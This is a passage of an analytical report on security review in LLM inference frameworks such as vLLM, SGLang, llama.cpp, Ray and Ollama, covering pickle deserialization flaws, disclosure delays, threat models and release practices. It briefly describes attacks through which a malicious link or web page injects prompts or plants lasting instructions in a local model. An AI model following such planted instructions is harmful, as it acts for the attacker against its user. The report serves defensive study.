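| vLLM 0.22.0 | 459 | 230 | 63 |
| vLLM 0.26.0 | 411 | 212 | 61 |
| vLLM 0.27.0 | 561 | 242 | 64 |

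More than a quarter of the contributors to each of these releases were new to the project. Newcomers are probably the least likely to know which internal channels an outsider can reach, so their changes depend more than most on a good reviewer.

The number of commits per month is less certain. Two releases a month, with about 500 commits each, would make roughly 1,000, but Luu counts 1,918 for June 2026. June may have been unusually busy, or the two counts may include different things.

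There doesn't seem to be a published count of active reviewers for either project. Dividing June's commits by the Linux Foundation's doubtful figure of 952 maintainers gives two changes each, but that average is meaningless if most of them never review anything. If, hypothetically, 50 people did all the reviewing, each would handle 20 to 38 changes a month, or one to two per working day, which doesn't sound impossible.

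The average counts a corrected typo the same as support for an entire new model, and it leaves out changes that reviewers read but that never get merged. Reviewers also can't share the work evenly, because only a few people understand any one part of the code.

SGLang has slowed down by one measure, the number of versions it releases. Excluding release candidates, its release history (SGLang, 2026) lists 54 versions in the first ten months of 2025 and 22 in the same months of 2026. Seventeen of the 22 were numbered releases and five were small follow-ups. Since late June, a numbered release has come out about every two weeks.

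Those releases still involve a lot of work. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence. An SGLang security fix from March 19, 2026 is number 20,904, and the *Environment variables* page of SGLang's current documentation refers to number 43,526. People have therefore opened more than 22,000 issues and pull requests in under nine months, or at least 2,600 a month. Many are bug reports or abandoned changes, but somebody has to sort through them.

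### Supporting a model on launch day

AI companies choose when to release open models, and users want to run them immediately. Frameworks compete to offer "day-0" support, meaning that a model works on the day it comes out. vLLM has advertised this for Kimi K3 and TML Inkling, and SGLang (2025) put day-0 support for DeepSeek-V3.2 at the top of its release notes for version 0.5.3.

A new model can require changes throughout the program. To support Kimi K3, a single release, vLLM 0.27.0, added the core model code, new GPU routines, support for compressed weights, and changes to both the Python and Rust front ends, which handle users' requests. The model also has to run well on many kinds of chip. Luu says vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 accelerator types, while its nightly end-to-end tests cover 17 combinations of model and hardware. A reviewer can't try most of the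 other combinations.

Luu argues that frequent releases reduce deadline pressure because a contributor who misses one can catch the next in two weeks. This makes sense for ordinary features, but frequent releases help much less when another company sets the launch date, since a reviewer who asks for an extra week may make the framework miss the launch. Developers do get some notice. For example, vLLM published a preview of its Kimi K3 support before announcing the finished version.

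It is hard to show that a particular launch let a security flaw through. The closest to a documented case of haste is SGLang's module for generating images and video. Orca Security, a cloud-security company, traced the module's message broker to a commit of November 5, 2025, and SGLang released that code in version 0.5.5 the next day. Developers may have reviewed the module for weeks before merging it, but anyone who watched only the main branch had about a day to object before the release. Three flaws in the module later received CVEs.

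### SGLang's pickle flaws in 2026

The module arrived in the same month that Oligo Security reported SGLang's earlier pickle fixes as incomplete. Over the following months, CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang that involved pickle or its relative dill:

| Published | CVE | Affected part | How the data arrives | Where it listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | CVE-2026-3059 | Image and video generation: broker | ZeroMQ | All networks, whatever the operator sets |
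| March | CVE-2026-3060 | Encoder disaggregation | ZeroMQ | All networks |
| March | CVE-2026-3989 | Script that replays crash records | A file | Nowhere |
| May | CVE-2026-7301 | Image and video generation: scheduler | ZeroMQ | The server's chosen address |
| May | CVE-2026-7304 | Custom logit processor, through dill | The ordinary API | The API's address |
| July | CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup | ZeroMQ | An external network address |

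All of these except the script are optional parts of the server. Encoder disaggregation moves the processing of images and similar inputs to separate processes or machines. A request can include a custom logit processor, a function that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens. Expert parallelism spreads the specialized parts of a large model across GPUs. Orca Security points out that an operator who serves only text with default settings would not be exposed to the two network flaws from March.

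The flag behind CVE-2026-7304 is optional and off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, according to Antiproof, another group of security researchers. The server accepted pickle data through the same API as users' questions, so an attacker could exploit the flaw without finding an internal port left open by mistake.

The broker contained a mistake that a reviewer could have caught without knowing anything about pickle. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it and always listened on every network interface. An operator could have set a private address and wrongly assumed the server was using it.

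Sources disagree about the scheduler's default address. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) gives it as 0.0.0.0. Antiproof says that the code defaults to 127.0.0.1 but that every serving example in the official installation guide sets 0.0.0.0. Antiproof's account is more detailed and probably more accurate. The practical difference is small, since most people start from the examples. A reviewer who checked only the default in the code would have been falsely reassured.

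The "path traversal" in that title is CVE-2026-7302, the third of the module's flaws. The server built the path for an uploaded image from a user-supplied filename, so an attacker could use a crafted name to place a file anywhere the server had permission to write. The flaw does not involve pickle, and web developers have known about this kind of mistake for decades.

### The silence, the patch and the move to msgpack

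Orca Security reported the broker flaw to SGLang on February 4, 2026. CERT/CC invited the maintainers to its coordination platform five days later, wrote to them directly on February 17, and eventually developed a patch itself, but got no reply. It again reported no reply in May, more than six weeks after notifying the project of the next group of flaws, and once more in July.

The maintainers did respond in public. In *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, contributor zwang86 (2026) proposed a fix for all three March flaws eight days after Orca Security published them. The project merged a version of it within another eight days. CERT/CC's coordinator then asked in the thread whether somebody could join its platform before the next disclosure. It seems more likely that nobody had the job of answering private reports than that the project was indifferent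 to security.

The same code in that pull request received both weak and strong reviews. The first draft kept pickle but used `SafeUnpickler`, a loader that consults lists of permitted and forbidden functions. One reviewer asked about speed, and zwang86 measured a negligible extra 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message. The reviewer then approved the change, adding that the flaws were less severe than their CVEs suggested because most operators run SGLang on private networks.

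One approval would have let the inadequate fix through, but a second, better-informed reviewer then explained that attackers could get around any such list, however carefully written. This reviewer wanted either msgpack, which can't call functions, or HMAC signatures like those in TensorRT-LLM. zwang86 cut the change down to the crash-record script and left the network flaws for later pull requests.

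The removed part of the draft also covered a `pickle.loads` call in the image module's scheduler, which appears to be the one CERT/CC published in May as CVE-2026-7301. SGLang's developers had therefore identified the line in March, correctly judged the proposed fix too weak, and still had no other fix in place two months later.

It isn't entirely clear when SGLang fixed the two March network flaws. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 addresses all three flaws, but the only pull request it cites is the one that zwang86 had narrowed to the script. The release came nine days after that merge, so the developers may well have added the other fixes in time.

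Replacing pickle everywhere takes longer than patching one line. Orca Security counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads` in SGLang. Some messages contain PyTorch arrays, which msgpack can't store directly, so each component needs its own conversion. To ease the change, CERT/CC's patch used msgpack first and fell back on pickle if that failed. But a pickle isn't valid msgpack, so an attacker's message would take the fallback. Nearly all of the patch's protection came from restricting the broker to its own machine.

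By July, the maintainers had "made strides" towards msgpack, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). But pickle was still the default for internal messages, and operators had to turn it off themselves. Speed and security don't conflict here, because according to an SGLang performance proposal on GitHub, pickle is a major bottleneck in one internal channel and msgpack should be faster.

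It is unclear which of these problems SGLang has fixed. Its current documentation refers to a version 1.0 and lists more than 200 environment variables, but not the one that switches pickle off. The developers may have finished the move and removed the switch, or they may never have documented it. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-7301 listed no patched version on May 29, but SGLang had put out 11 more numbered releases by the end of October, one of which may have fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14890*, the official record of the July flaw, lists versions up to 0.5.14 as affected. Six days after version 0.5.15 came out, CERT/CC published the flaw and said that no patch existed, so 0.5.14 may only be the last version somebody checked.

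thenote.app's *VU#281278*, a summary of a separate, later CERT/CC note, describes six unpatched SGLang flaws. One bypasses the `SafeUnpickler` loader's list of forbidden functions, as the second reviewer had predicted.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method can estimate undiscovered flaws if two groups search the same code independently. A large overlap suggests that they have found most of what is there. Chapman's formula is a version adjusted for small samples:

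```text
estimated total = (first group's finds + 1) × (second group's finds + 1) / (shared finds + 1) − 1
```

Orca Security and Antiproof both searched SGLang for flaws in early 2026. CERT/CC thanks an Orca researcher for reporting all three March flaws, but Orca credits the crash-record flaw to CERT/CC, so by its own account Orca found two. Antiproof found four, including the broker flaw that Orca also found. Antiproof reported that flaw to the maintainers the day before Orca published its article.

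These counts give (3 × 5 / 2) − 1 = 6.5 flaws in total. The two groups found five different flaws, so between one and two would remain undiscovered. If Orca were also credited with the third flaw, the formula would give 9, with six found and three remaining.

This estimate is only an illustration, because one more or one fewer shared flaw changes it substantially. If Orca's two flaws and Antiproof's four had not overlapped, the estimate would have been 14. If Antiproof had found both of Orca's, it would have been 4, implying that no flaws were left to find. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one group's choices don't affect the other's. Here, both groups were drawn to pickle and to the same new module. Searchers who favor the same places find more of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

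It does seem to have been too low. There are nine more flaws besides the five: the crash-record flaw, the expert-parallel flaw, the six in CERT/CC's separate note, and one in the code that loads tokenizers, which AI Alert's *CVE-2026-7669* describes. Some of the nine, though, may be in code that developers added later. Orca Security's count of `pickle.loads` calls was a much better guide to where more flaws might be, even though an attacker can't reach every call.

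### How a sound review can expire

Code that was safe when reviewed can become unsafe without anyone editing it. This seems to have happened to vLLM's handling of prompt embeddings (embeddings sent in place of text).

PyTorch can store an array in sparse form, which saves space by recording only the nonzero values and their positions. To expand the array, the program reserves memory for its full size and writes each value at its recorded position. If a position lies outside the array, the program writes outside the reserved memory. PyTorch has a check that rejects such positions.

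vLLM loaded users' embeddings with `torch.load` and the restrictive `weights_only=True` setting, checked that the result was an array of an accepted type, then expanded it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking sparse arrays by default. A malformed embedding could then crash vLLM and might let an attacker run code. Versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 had the flaw.

vLLM upgraded to PyTorch 2.8.0 in version 0.10.2, a release with 740 commits from 266 contributors, according to its release notes. To spot the security risk in that upgrade, a reviewer would have had to know that PyTorch had changed a default, that vLLM accepted arrays from untrusted users, and that vLLM's code for loading them relied on the old behavior.

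vLLM's own advisory tells the story differently. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) says PyTorch turned off sparse validation around version 2.0, for speed. If that were the whole explanation, the original review would have been wrong from the start. But the affected versions begin exactly with the upgrade to 2.8.0, which supports OSV. Most likely, PyTorch turned off the general check early on and kept a separate one for loaded files until 2.8.0.

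The repair had the same problem. vLLM first disabled prompt embeddings by default, which protected most users but left the flaw for anyone who turned them back on. Its developers then switched PyTorch's check on while loading each array and restored the previous setting afterwards. That setting applies to the whole process, so it can go wrong when the server loads two arrays at once:

1. The first loader notes that the check is off and turns it on.
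2. The second loader begins, with the check already on.
3. The first loader finishes and turns the check off again.
4. The second loader carries on without the check.

Each loader behaves correctly on its own. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* dates the problem to a release candidate for version 0.20.2, well after the original flaw. The guard may have been safe until another change let the server load several embeddings from one chat request at the same time. Version 0.26.0 fixed the problem.

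vLLM moved to PyTorch 2.11 in version 0.20.0 and to 2.13 in version 0.27.0, so assumptions like this come up for renewal several times a year. Luu explains that the project pins its dependencies for testing and runs the full test suite whenever it updates them. That catches upgrades that break normal use. Valid embeddings kept working after PyTorch dropped its check, so only a test that sends an invalid one and expects vLLM to reject it would have failed.

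### Whether speed is the cause

The best-known evidence on rapid releases is *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014), which compared the vulnerabilities reported in the Firefox web browser's frequent releases with those in its extended-support versions, which changed much more slowly. The two shared most of their code, so many other explanations for a difference could be ruled out. The frequent releases did not have higher vulnerability rates. Attackers also seemed to need time to learn new code, which protected it for a while.

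This counts against a simple link between speed and flaws, but Firefox is a favorable case. Mozilla, its developer, employed security staff and normally put each change through several test versions before ordinary users got it. Frequent releases can therefore still allow months of checking. SGLang's image module, by contrast, went from the main branch to a release in a day. The period of grace is probably shorter now, since AI tools can help an attacker understand unfamiliar code quickly.

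SGLang's history also doesn't fit the simple explanation that fast releases outrun review. It published far fewer versions in 2026 than in 2025, yet the pickle flaws kept appearing. This is weak evidence, because fewer releases don't necessarily mean fewer changes. The dill flaw is stronger evidence. It dates from version 0.4.1.post7, released in January 2025, and CERT/CC published it 16 months later. Haste might explain why nobody noticed it in the first week, but not why it remained for more than a year when a text search for `dill.loads` would have found it in seconds.

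A project with frequent releases can deliver fixes quickly. vLLM 0.26.0 listed six security changes, including the removal of a cache that used pickle, and users didn't have to wait months for them. But a fast schedule only helps once somebody has written the fix. Antiproof told SGLang about the scheduler flaw on March 10, and 80 days later GitHub still listed no patched version, although SGLang had released five versions in the meantime.

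Fast development probably makes review worse, since it leaves less time for each change and adds more features than any reviewer can follow. But the SGLang case suggests that a lack of assigned responsibility matters more. Nobody seems to have been in charge of answering private reports, removing known dangerous calls, or deciding whether a new subsystem was ready to be exposed to a network, and a slower schedule would not have changed that.

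### Release gates and slower branches

vLLM already delays releases for reasons other than security. In May 2026, version 0.20.0 broke one model on certain GPUs and badly slowed another, and the project needed two emergency patches within days. Luu says the speed and accuracy checks on release candidates didn't exist at the time, and the project built them in response. If no candidate passes by the end of release week, the release waits.

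A security gate could work the same way. The release manager could start each candidate in its main configurations, list the ports it opens and the addresses it listens on, and compare them with the previous release. A named person would have to explain any new port reachable from a network. The project could also hold a release if it added a feature with an unresolved critical report against it. Neither rule would catch a timing flaw like the one in the embedding guard, but the port check would have shown SGLang's new broker listening on every network in version 0.5.5, if someone had tested the image module.

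Maintainers can also offer cautious users a stable branch, in which they freeze one version and add only fixes, as Mozilla does with extended-support Firefox. A branch of SGLang frozen in October 2025 would not have contained the image module or its three flaws. It would still have contained the dill flaw, which was nine months old by then, so someone also needs to search old code for flaws.

Keeping such a branch takes a lot of work when the software changes this quickly. At June's rate, a vLLM branch would be about 11,500 commits behind after six months, and a fix written for the current code might not fit the old version at all. Luu's related argument for frequent releases is that a fix from a few days ago is usually easy to move across. A stable branch also can't run the newest models, and running them is the main reason many people upgrade. It suits a company that has settled on one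 model and wants its server to stay the same, and such a company could reasonably pay for the maintenance.

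## What projects leave to the operator to protect

A slower schedule would give reviewers more time, but they would still have to decide which dangers they are responsible for preventing. A project's threat model settles much of this in advance by leaving some dangers to the operator, the person or organization running the server.

### How a threat model changes a review

The invented worker process described earlier listened on every network and loaded pickles from anyone who connected. If the project counts other machines on the network as possible attackers, a reviewer should reject that code. If the project trusts all messages between machines, the code is working as intended, and a competent reviewer could approve it. But that approval makes sense only while operators keep strangers off the network, and often nothing in the code ensures that they do.

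Threat models also affect which flaws get a CVE. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck assigned one to Ray, the cluster software that vLLM can use, because Ray left authentication off by default. VulnCheck withdrew it six days later at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that it was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". It also overlapped with an older CVE. Two projects with identical code could therefore have different numbers of CVEs because one promised less security, so CVE counts are a poor basis for ranking projects.

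### What vLLM and llama.cpp promise

vLLM's developers tell operators to put the machines of a cluster on an isolated network. They are also frank about the limits of the API key, an optional password for the server. The table shows which interfaces have authentication, according to vLLM's security guide:

| vLLM interface | Built-in authentication | Advice to operators |
|---|---|---|
| API paths starting with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference` | A key, if the operator sets one | Don't rely on the key alone |
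| Other paths on the same server | None | Block them with a reverse proxy |
| Traffic between machines | None by default | Use an isolated network |
| Optional gRPC service, a second way to send requests | None | Allow only trusted services to connect |

A reverse proxy is a separate server that sits in front of vLLM and forwards only the requests the operator allows. It matters because one of the unprotected paths, `/invocations`, runs the model just as the protected ones do. An operator who sets a key without reading the rest of the guide could believe the model is private when anyone who can reach the server can use it. The guide might confuse even careful readers, because it lists `/inference/v1/generate` both as a path that requires the key and as a way to bypass it.

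llama.cpp takes a different approach and lists the parts of its code in which a flaw counts as a vulnerability. In early 2026 these were the core library, the ggml calculation library, the Python package for GGUF files, and the server. For the server, llama.cpp's policy excludes the web interface, experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments, and bugs that only make the server unavailable. The maintainers want people to report excluded problems as ordinary public issues.

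When a flaw is reported publicly, attackers can learn of it as early as the maintainers do. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) describes how a malicious link could submit a message to the model as if the user had typed it. If the user had enabled tools and allowed them to run without confirmation, the message could lead to code running on the machine. Corona reported the flaw publicly, as the policy asks.

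The maintainers may still fix a bug that their policy excludes. In November 2026 they fixed a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server hang it and use up its memory, even though the earlier policy had excluded that kind of problem.

### Five flaws in llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp's RPC (remote procedure call) server is the service with the raw-memory-address flaws described earlier. It is optional, and it has no authentication. llama.cpp's own notes call it "fragile and insecure" and tell people never to run it on an open network. In April 2025, Gerganov (2025), in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, added a similar warning to the security policy.

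The policy is ambiguous about the code that processes RPC messages. That code is in the ggml directory, which the policy covers, but the policy also excludes everything in its advice on safe use, which includes keeping the RPC server off untrusted networks. A researcher who found a memory error there could reasonably report it either privately or in public.

The warnings seem to have affected how much attention the code received. *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) reported that the project had stopped issuing security advisories for the component until it had more confidence in the implementation. None of llama.cpp's fuzz targets in OSS-Fuzz covered the RPC server either. Rohlf wrote a target for it as a side project and immediately found several crashes, none of which an attacker could use to run code. More than eight months later, the six targets described earlier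 still did not cover the server.

Rohlf also noticed that the server identified its blocks of memory to clients by their real addresses, which helps an attacker exploit other flaws, and proposed using random identifiers instead. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a route to remote code execution that relies partly on addresses leaked by the same command, so the project apparently hadn't adopted this proposal by early 2026.

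That was one of at least five RPC flaws to receive a CVE in 2026:

| Published | CVE | Mistake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CVE-2026-34159 | Skipped all bounds checks if one field was zero | Advisory and fix |
| August | CVE-2026-39909 | Used memory after releasing it | Fix |
| August | CVE-2026-78147 | Did not check the fields that describe a calculation | Issue closed automatically for inactivity |
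| September | CVE-2026-86317 | Let a malformed size trigger an internal failure check | Issue closed automatically for inactivity |
| November | CVE-2026-137567 | Skipped a bounds check for an empty array | Fix |

The November flaw was in how the server handled a client's request to copy one array over another. The server has to check that the destination lies inside memory it has reserved, but it skipped this check if the destination array had no elements. It still made the copy, so an attacker could write outside the reserved memory and crash the server or run code. A developer might have thought skipping the check was harmless because an empty array takes up no space.

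ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, rates it 9.8, which is probably the CVSS 3.1 score under the same assumptions. Both scores apply to a machine that runs the RPC server and that the attacker can reach. Someone who runs llama.cpp on one computer and has never started the RPC server isn't affected. The fix came out two days before publication, and there were no reports of attacks in the days after.

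The project plainly told users that authentication was missing, which excuses that omission but not the missing bounds check. Nobody intended the server to write outside its memory, even for a trusted client. The April flaw should also have made reviewers suspicious of zeros. The builds without the bounds check start at b11450, long after the April repair in b8492, so this flaw reached users when a similar one was already public.

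The two automatic closures are more worrying than either mistake. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) explains that the April repair rejected one bad value but left other fields in the same kind of message unchecked. Someone reported this, but the issue expired. VulDB's *ggml-org llama.cpp RPC Server ggml-rpc.cpp deserialize_tensor assertion* (2026) describes a less harmful flaw whose issue also expired. The maintainers may have fixed both flaws later, but users can't tell from a closed issue. They did repair the more serious use-after-free error, which VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) scores at 9.2.

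### Ray and the trusted network

Ray's developers have a better reason to rely on network isolation, because Ray is designed to run code that users submit. In the security documentation, they tell operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster and to run only trusted code. Anyone who can reach the dashboard or the job submission interface can run arbitrary code. Ray also uses a serializer related to pickle for its internal messages, but fixing that alone would achieve little while a stranger could still submit a job.

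Researchers published five CVEs for Ray in November 2023. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company behind Ray, called the reported problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It had already fixed four. The fifth was that Ray let users submit a job without logging in. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* marks it as disputed and includes the company's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray isn't meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

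Attackers exploited CVE-2023-48022 in Ray. In 2024, Oligo Security told Anyscale that it had evidence of attacks on exposed clusters, and Anyscale released a tool that operators could use to check their own. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* describes the clusters as "misconfigured", which is a little unfair to the operators. They had left Ray reachable from outside, but open-source Ray had no built-in authentication to turn on, so they had to configure the network or a separate proxy exactly right.

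CVE-2025-62593 was a bigger problem for Ray's position because it affected developers whose Ray service was reachable only from their own machine. A web page could use DNS rebinding to reach the service through the developer's browser. Browsers normally let a page read responses only from the site it came from, and they recognize that site partly by its name. An attacker who controls the name can point it at the visitor's own machine after the page has loaded. The browser then sends the page's requests to the local service and treats that service as the original site.

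Ray tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", but a web page could bypass this check in Firefox and Safari, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). A malicious advertisement was enough to start an attack. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025, but in August 2026 CISA reported that attackers were exploiting it and gave US federal agencies three days to update.

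A developer could have followed the advice about trusted networks exactly and still been vulnerable. A reviewer who sees a service bound to 127.0.0.1 should therefore also check whether it rejects requests addressed to an unfamiliar hostname or requires a token that a web page wouldn't have.

The same release of Ray introduced such a token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, calls it "opt-out", but operators had to turn it on. Anyscale planned to enable it by default later, to give existing users time to adapt. VulnCheck had tried to record Ray's lack of authentication by default as a flaw.

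### Ollama's local default

Ollama has long listened on 127.0.0.1 by default and has no built-in authentication for its local API. This is sensible for one person with a laptop, because other machines can't connect and nobody has to manage a password. But if someone changes the address so that a colleague can use the model, everyone else on that network can use it too.

The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that one Windows setup of NVIDIA's NemoClaw software exposed Ollama's API without authentication. A web page could use DNS rebinding to reach the API and plant lasting instructions in the model. If NVIDIA's engineers can connect Ollama unsafely, some operators will probably make the same mistake.

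Requiring a token would probably have stopped that page, as it would have stopped the attack on Ray. But a token doesn't stop every attack through a browser. In the llama.cpp case, Corona points out that an API key doesn't help if the user's web interface already has it, because the malicious link makes that interface send the message.

### A protection that vLLM did promise

vLLM's API key belongs in another category because the project offered it as a way to keep strangers out. The bypass described earlier broke that promise from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, more than two years of releases, according to OSV's record for CVE-2026-48746. Nobody needed to argue about whether this was a vulnerability. A request without the key should have failed, and it succeeded.

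But the bypass gave attackers less than its critical 9.1 score suggests. On a server that also exposed `/invocations`, anyone could already run the model without a key, which was a documented limitation. The bypass mattered more where operators had blocked the unprotected paths with a proxy, provided the proxy let the crafted request through.

The design also makes future mistakes likely. vLLM requires the key only on paths with certain prefixes, so any path a developer adds elsewhere is open unless someone remembers to protect it. Requiring the key everywhere except on a few listed paths, such as the health check, would be safer. That change would have protected `/invocations`, but it might not have stopped the bypass, since an attacker may have been able to disguise a request as one of the exceptions.

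### What counts of exposed servers can show

Internet scans suggest that operators often don't follow the advice about private networks. Oligo Security found the thousands of open ZeroMQ sockets mentioned earlier, though its November 2025 report gives no exact total or scan date. For Ray, Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* puts the number of exposed servers at over 230,000, without a date or a method. That figure is hard to trust as a count of separate machines, because repeated scans over several months can count a server again each time its address changes.

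A researcher would have to send a pickle to an exposed ZeroMQ socket to find out whether it loads them, and can't properly do that to a stranger's machine. A count of vLLM servers could be more precise, since vLLM reveals its version to anyone who asks, even if the operator has set an API key. A researcher could tell from the version whether the server had the bypass, but not whether a proxy blocked the attack. Some servers in any scan may also be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

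Scans can't reach a company's internal network, where most traffic between vLLM machines should be, so they also miss the clusters that an intruder there could take over. Nor can they find services that listen only on 127.0.0.1, like the ones the Ray browser flaw exposed. The counts are poor evidence of how many machines an attacker could take over, though they are decent evidence that many operators ignore or never see the warnings.

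### Speed and control against safe defaults

One argument for leaving protection to operators is speed, because a model split across several machines exchanges data at every step, and even a small delay is repeated for each token. PyTorch's developers say they omitted an authorization protocol for performance reasons. Another argument is that operators control firewalls and user accounts, which a framework can't manage for them. A password in the program also wouldn't replace an isolated network.

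A platform can also provide these protections once for many operators. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a policy in its OpenShift AI platform that puts Ray clusters in a controlled network by default. Limiting what a volunteer project like llama.cpp promises to secure also lets reviewers concentrate on the code most people run.

Speed doesn't justify leaving out every protection, though. Encrypting large arrays could well slow a cluster down, but a program can check who is connecting just once, at the start, and listening on one address instead of all of them doesn't slow it down. Skipping encryption on a private cluster is therefore much easier to defend than accepting connections from anyone on every network.

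Supporters of safe defaults argue that most people run software with roughly its default settings or as the installation examples show, and SGLang's examples opened the server to every network. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* quotes Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, who thought that if Ray wasn't going to authenticate users, it could at least have blocked connections from outside the local network by default. Many people who install these programs are experts in machine learning, not network security, and they will see a warning in a security guide only if they open it.

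The attacks on Ray support the second view, at least for anything that starts automatically or that ordinary users connect to. The first is more reasonable for an optional component like the RPC server, which somebody has to start deliberately. A framework could serve both groups by accepting only local connections unless the operator sets a key or explicitly turns off the key requirement. An expert with a private network would then have to change one setting.

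## Whether fixing flaws after release makes up for thin review

Operators can close a port, but they usually depend on the developers to repair the code behind it. Defenders of open source argue that such repairs make up for much of what thin review misses. They reason that anyone can read published code, so many people check it and someone eventually notices the flaws that reviewers missed. Raymond (1999) wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

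Inference frameworks give this argument some support. Outsiders found nearly all the flaws described so far, and public code made that much easier. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Six things have to happen:

1. Someone looks at the code and recognizes the flaw.
2. That person reports it to the developers.
3. The developers answer.
4. They release a fix.
5. Users learn that they need it.
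6. Users update before an attacker acts.

If each of the six steps works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all six work for only about 53% of flaws (0.9⁶). The 90% is hypothetical, but the example shows how a project could do fairly well at every step and still leave many users exposed.

### Who looks, and what they report

vLLM gets plenty of attention. It had 37 CVEs by June 2026, according to both CVEFeed and another tracking site's page, *vllm-project vllm Vulnerabilities*. CVEFeed rates eight of them critical, 15 high, 11 medium and two low, with one unrated. It attributes 10 to 2024, which would leave 27 for 2025 and the first months of 2026. The split is rough, because a flaw can get its number in one year and come out in the next, as CVE-2024-11041 did.

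The number of reported flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean the code is getting worse. The X41 audit and the GRIEF fuzzer both added to vLLM's total by finding flaws that were already in its code.

The age of each flaw at discovery would be more informative than the number of flaws. If most new CVEs concern old code, people are clearing a backlog, but if most concern code from the last few releases, reviewers are still letting new flaws through. In vLLM, the authentication bypass was more than two years old, while the timing flaw in the embedding guard was only a few releases old.

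Many reports lead nowhere. On April 1, 2026, huntr's public page for vLLM listed 21 reports dated that year, compared with five for the whole of 2025:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | 12 |
| Duplicate | 4 |
| Spam | 2 |
| Closed by the sender | 1 |
| Pending | 1 |
| Received a CVE | 1 |

At least seven of the 21 reports concerned server paths that vLLM's API key doesn't protect, a limitation that vLLM's security guide describes. All seven were marked as duplicates or not applicable. That may be fair under vLLM's threat model, but the reports came from six people. If that many people who study the code mistake the design for a flaw, ordinary operators will probably misunderstand it too.

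Bounties don't seem to explain the growth in reports. Reports of three pickle flaws from 2024 earned $1,500 each, and a report of a denial-of-service flaw earned $750, but by April 2026 the page offered $0 at every severity level. The queue also covers only part of what vLLM receives, because the project asks people to report flaws through a private form on GitHub.

### What vLLM does with a report

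A vulnerability management team sorts the reports that arrive through that form. This is already better than the situation at SGLang, where CERT/CC's private messages repeatedly went unanswered. Under vLLM's security policy, as it stood in June 2026, the severity of a flaw determines where developers write the fix:

| Severity | Typical flaw | Where developers write the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Remote code execution with no login | Private copy of the code |
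| High | Remote code execution only in special setups, such as several machines | Private copy of the code |
| Moderate | An attacker can make the server unavailable | Public pull request |
| Low | Minor leaks of information | Public pull request |

The rule about where to write fixes is probably recent. An April 2026 copy of the policy in one developer's fork doesn't include it, though a fork can be out of date.

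vLLM's reason for public fixes is that more people can check them and adopt them sooner. That is sensible, given how often a first patch turns out to be incomplete. The cost is that attackers can read the fix before most users can install it. A fix that just misses one of vLLM's releases could be public for two weeks or more before it reaches a numbered version.

For a flaw that only crashes the server, this may be an acceptable trade-off. But the team has to judge the severity correctly at the start. If it had judged that the malformed-embedding flaw could only crash the server, it would have fixed the flaw in public under this rule. The policy lets the team make exceptions, for example if attackers are already using a flaw.

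vLLM also warns some organizations privately, typically a few days before a release. When Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced the scheme, only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. By June 2026, organizations that ship or use vLLM could apply if they had a large internal deployment, an established security team or a record of contributing to the project. The team decides each case, and it can remove anyone who reveals a flaw early.

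Advance notice of a flaw gives large companies time to prepare, but a small company or university lab will normally hear about it at the same time as attackers. vLLM can't easily fix that by notifying everyone early, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

### The Ollama leak

Ollama's handling of CVE-2026-7482 shows how the later steps can fail even when the first four work. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains the flaw, which was in the code for quantization, or converting a model's numbers to a different precision, usually to save memory. The converter took the size of each array from the model file's description without checking it against the data present. If the stated size was too large, the converter kept reading into neighboring memory and saved whatever it found in the new model. The saved data could include other users' prompts and the server's access keys.

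Go normally prevents such reads, but Ollama's developers bypassed that protection with its `unsafe` package. According to Cyera, they used the package nowhere else, so a reviewer could have found the risky code with a text search.

The repair was quick compared with the public warning:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama | 0 |
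| February 13 | Cyera asked Ollama to acknowledge the report | 11 |
| February 25 | Ollama replied with a proposed fix, and Cyera confirmed it | 23 |
| By February 27 | Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 | 25 at most |
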